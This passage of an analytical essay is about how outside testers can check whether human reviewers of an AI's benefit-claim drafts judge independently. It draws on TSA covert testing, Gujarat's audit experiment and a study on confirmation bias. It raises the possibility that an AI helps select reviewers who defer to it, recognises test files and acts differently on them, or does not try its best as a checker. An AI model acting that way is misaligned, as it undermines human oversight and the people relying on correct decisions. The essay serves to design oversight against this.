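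Planting errors frequently can distort the results, however. If the AI makes one error in 1,000 drafts and outsiders add 18, a reviewer will encounter errors 19 times as often as usual. She may become more alert, which would help claimants during the test, but her catch rate would then overstate how well she normally works. Outsiders could limit this by spreading the planted errors over a longer period.

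### How testing went wrong at airports

The TSA's experience shows that a sound test can produce poor data. GAO found that nearly 14 per cent of airports submitted no threat image results in fiscal year 2013. TSA officials said that airports had switched the tests off for long periods because new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, and that some older machines couldn't upload results automatically. The agency had no procedure for identifying which airports' results were missing. GAO considered the data too incomplete to describe national trends.

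A separate programme sent people through checkpoints with prohibited items. Local TSA staff ran these tests, and in 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Officers generally did worse in the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. TSA officials suspected that officers had known they were being tested. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding role players the officers wouldn't recognise.

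An agency that planted errors in its own reviewers' work could have the same trouble, especially if the manager who chose the errors was also accountable for the results. Outside testers aren't always stricter, though. Pass rates in the TSA's annual certification exams fell in 2010 after its own staff took over the scoring from a contractor, and officials said the staff had been less flexible.

The choice of which errors to plant also matters. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that the two TSA offices running covert tests did not fully document why they had chosen particular scenarios. If the outsiders at the benefits agency planted only arithmetic slips, reviewers could catch most of them without ever questioning the AI's reading of the law. After the test, the outsiders could publish their reasons for choosing each type of error, so that others could see what the test had left out.

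### Mistakes in common with the AI

Reviewers who catch most planted errors can still share the AI's blind spots, because people can plant only the errors they think of. To check, outsiders could ask reviewers to decide old claims without seeing the AI's drafts, then compare the reviewers' mistakes with the AI's.

The comparison must allow for mistakes that the AI and the reviewer share by chance. Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims and the reviewer is wrong on 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about five claims. If they are both wrong on 25, they share five times as many mistakes as expected by chance. Error consistency, a measure researchers now use to compare AI models, is suitable for this comparison. Goel and colleagues note that its designers originally used it to compare the mistakes of image-recognition systems with those of people.

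Outsiders could test a reviewer on 50 claims that the AI got wrong and 50 that it got right. A reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's would get about five wrong in each group, while one who shares half of the AI's errors would get about 25 wrong in the first group and four in the second. A short test of ordinary claims wouldn't work well, because 100 claims would include only about five AI errors, and the reviewer who shares half of the AI's errors would have only an even chance of repeating three or more of them.

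A high overlap doesn't prove that the AI selected people who resemble it. Some claims are hard for everyone, and all the agency's applicants may have learned the job from the same misleading guidance. The outsiders would therefore also need to measure the overlap among applicants the AI rejected, which they could do by paying a random sample of them to take the same test. If appointees repeated 25 of the AI's 50 errors and rejected applicants repeated 15, the screening would seem to favour people with the AI's blind spots.

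A paid test of rejected applicants would also give the agency some evidence of how they would have performed, which it normally never learns. The test couldn't show how they would behave after a year in the job, and rejected applicants might not try hard.

Outsiders could then give everyone a second set of similar claims with the drafts visible. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the AI's errors when the drafts are hidden but 12 per cent when she can see them is able to judge independently but isn't doing so. A reviewer who catches 50 per cent in both cases shares a blind spot with the AI but isn't copying it. Better working habits might help the first reviewer, while the second needs colleagues with different knowledge.

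### A comparison panel

All these results are easier to interpret if the agency also has reviewers whom the AI did not help choose. A low catch rate among the reviewers it did help choose might come from heavy workloads or poor training, but those causes would affect both groups.

The agency could choose the second group by lot from all applicants who meet the basic requirements. It would give both groups the same pay, training and deadlines, and assign drafts to them at random. Outsiders would plant the same errors in both groups' drafts. Neither the reviewers nor the people counting their objections should know who belongs to which group. If the reviewers the AI chose catch fewer errors than those chosen by lot, its screening is doing harm.

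Similar catch rates wouldn't prove that the AI had avoided selecting for deference. Suppose reviewers chosen by lot would be right 70 per cent of the time by themselves and copy the AI on 20 per cent of drafts, while reviewers chosen by the AI would be right 90 per cent of the time by themselves but copy it on 40 per cent. The panel chosen by lot would catch 56 per cent of errors and the AI's panel 54 per cent. The AI would have found more skilled reviewers, but their extra copying would offset their skill at catching errors. Its panel would still raise far fewer false alarms, so the agency might reasonably prefer it. But reviewers with the same skill who copied the AI on only 20 per cent of drafts would catch 72 per cent of errors.

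The agency could instead ask another body, such as an appeals tribunal, to choose the second panel. The tribunal would probably find more competent people than a lottery would. But if its panel did better, outsiders couldn't tell whether the AI had selected for deference or the tribunal was good at hiring. A lottery provides a clearer baseline, although it too draws only from people who applied.

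Ninety planted errors per group are enough to compare two particular groups of reviewers. To learn whether the AI's way of choosing people tends to produce worse reviewers, outsiders must also allow for differences between individuals. If true catch rates within each panel vary by about 15 percentage points, five people per panel are too few to distinguish average catch rates of 50 and 70 per cent with 80 per cent power, however many errors the outsiders plant. They would need about 14 people per panel, with 18 planted errors per person. An agency with five reviewer posts would have to combine its results with those of other agencies or wait for several rounds of appointments.

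### Gujarat's auditors

A large experiment in India compared overseers appointed in two ways. The state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. The system had safeguards on paper: an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

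Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying
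- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system. They found that 56 per cent of readings met the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85 per cent. The gap was wider than average for airborne particles, such as dust and soot. The auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit, and the engineers found 59 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had invented figures that would satisfy the regulator without attracting attention.

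Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so Duflo and colleagues could not experimentally separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the other three. Some of their other evidence suggests that pay and checking mattered. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. There were also tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system when one of their clients had recently had an unannounced visit. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes could have contributed.

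The new system mainly changed how auditors behaved, so the experiment also doesn't show that random assignment found more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, similar to the 15 points they found across all firms. A smaller comparison that also used the engineers' measurements pointed the same way, though that result could be due to chance.

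This limits what an agency can infer about selection. Gujarat's auditors could lose business if they displeased a plant, while reviewers who defer to an AI may sincerely believe that it is right. If the agency paid its randomly chosen reviewers better and checked them more often than the ones the AI chose, those differences alone might explain a better catch rate. To test the effect of selection, the agency must change only how it chooses reviewers.

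The experiment is stronger evidence for independent measurement. Auditors, plants and the regulator had told the researchers that the old system produced unreliable information, but the reports alone couldn't show how unreliable. The engineers could measure the problem because they took their own readings, using the same methods as the auditors. Outsiders at the benefits agency would similarly need to decide claims for themselves, which becomes difficult if the AI decides claims better than they do.

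### When the AI outperforms its checkers

Suppose the AI is right on 99.9 per cent of claims and the best available specialist on 97 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 31 claims in every 1,000, and the AI will be wrong on only about one of those. An answer key written by the specialist would therefore mark about 30 of the AI's correct claims as errors. Reviewers who accepted those 30 claims would appear to be deferring to the AI's mistakes.

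Planted errors partly avoid this problem, because the person who introduces an error knows where it is. She doesn't have to be better than the AI at deciding claims, because she can take a draft that the AI and several specialists agree on, change a date, and be fairly sure that the result is wrong. But the errors people can invent may be easier to find than the errors that a very accurate AI still makes. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the planted errors and 20 per cent of the AI's own, the test will make them look four times as effective as they are.

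Real errors would make a better test. Outsiders could collect cases in which a court overturned the AI's draft, a tax return later contradicted it, or a newer version of the AI corrected an older one and specialists confirmed the correction. These cases take time to accumulate and include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. The cases may also become too easy as the AI improves.

The screening AI could write errors that are harder to spot, and it would have the answers. But it would be setting the test for people it had helped to choose, and it can't deliberately include a type of mistake it hasn't detected in its own work. A different company's AI would avoid part of that conflict of interest, but it may have missed the same type, since leading models share many mistakes.

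A second AI can be a much weaker check if it shares the first one's mistakes. Suppose each AI is wrong on one claim in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on one claim in a million. If the second AI repeats half of the first one's errors, they will both be wrong on 500 in a million. The second AI can still catch the other half, but its agreement doesn't confirm that a draft is correct. Outsiders could measure the overlap on claims with known answers, although those claims may be easier than the ones they most need to check.

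Some of the proposed tests don't require anyone to know the right answer. Paired files on discretionary claims show whether the AI prefers agreement when neither answer is wrong. Outsiders could also give reviewers the same claim with a draft approval for some and a draft refusal for others. If 90 per cent of those shown the approval approve the claim, but only 30 per cent of those shown the refusal do, the draft is strongly influencing their decisions. The test wouldn't show who was right to change their mind, but it would show that many reviewers weren't reaching their own conclusions.

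### Recognising a test

An AI might recognise paired files as a test for bias because their wording is unusually tidy or because the same CV arrives twice. Even an honest, aligned AI might then take more care with them than with its other 200 applications, and its test scores would then be a poor guide to its ordinary work.

Outsiders can make test applications harder for the AI to recognise by editing real applications instead of inventing new ones, and by submitting the two versions weeks apart. To check whether this works, they could mix 100 test files with 100 real ones and ask people and a separate copy of the AI to pick out the tests. Guessing would usually classify between 43 and 57 per cent of the files correctly, so a much higher score would mean that the test files were recognisable. A low score from the AI isn't reassuring unless outsiders are sure that it is aligned, because it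 might not have tried its best.

Reviewers may recognise planted errors too, as airport officers seem to have recognised local role players. They may also know when a test is coming. In Gujarat, factories scheduled audit visits in advance and could have run their pollution filters just for the day, so the engineers' unannounced visits were useful. Outsiders could compare how often reviewers catch planted errors with how often they catch real errors found in a random recheck. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of planted errors and 50 per cent of real ones, the planted ones would be too easy or too conspicuous.

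Applicants can also prepare for tests, since coaches will learn any disputed claims that appear in every hiring round. Using new claims each round reduces this problem but requires new answer keys.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

The outsiders themselves can defer to the AI, and an experiment suggests that giving them more time and letting them research each claim may not be enough to prevent this. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 difficult two-choice questions each, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

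Participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw an answer from a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers described as correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was right on 75 per cent of the questions. After updating their estimates, participants spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

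On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But they ended up right only 73 to 74 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every answer the model gave. The guidance didn't help overall. For problems the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

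Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In their written comments, some participants treated a lack of contradicting evidence as support for the model. One found the research inconclusive and sided with the AI because it was usually right. Relying on the AI's track record is reasonable for a single question, but it can't reveal when the AI is wrong.

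The experiment had no group that researched the questions without seeing the model's answer, so it can't show how much of the effect came from seeing that answer first. Misleading information online might have persuaded people anyway. The participants mostly worked outside their own fields, with a model that is now several years old. Recchia and colleagues caution that the effect may not appear with expert judges or better methods of checking.

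They also question an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Their reanalysis of its conversations about general-knowledge questions found that participants sent an average of 5.6 messages per conversation when they answered wrongly and 4.5 when they answered correctly. Harder questions may explain the difference, but it also fits a strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting what the AI says. That strategy can raise accuracy without anyone spotting a mistake in the AI's reasoning, and it provides less and less oversight as the AI becomes more knowledgeable than the person about almost everything.

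Recchia and colleagues warn that the same bias could affect someone judging whether a capable model is telling the truth about being aligned, because that person may already expect the model to be right. An auditor is in much the same position if she reads the screening AI's account of how it selected for independence and then looks through its files for supporting examples. She would probably find some, since even a strongly biased process will have shortlisted a few critics.

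The outsiders at the benefits agency could guard against this by having two specialists decide each claim and record their reasons before seeing the AI's draft or each other's answers. The specialists would then compare their answers with the AI's. If they couldn't work out the correct decision, they would record it as undetermined instead of assuming the AI was right. If 300 of 1,000 claims ended that way, the outsiders could report a catch rate for the other 700 but would have to admit that they had none for those 300.
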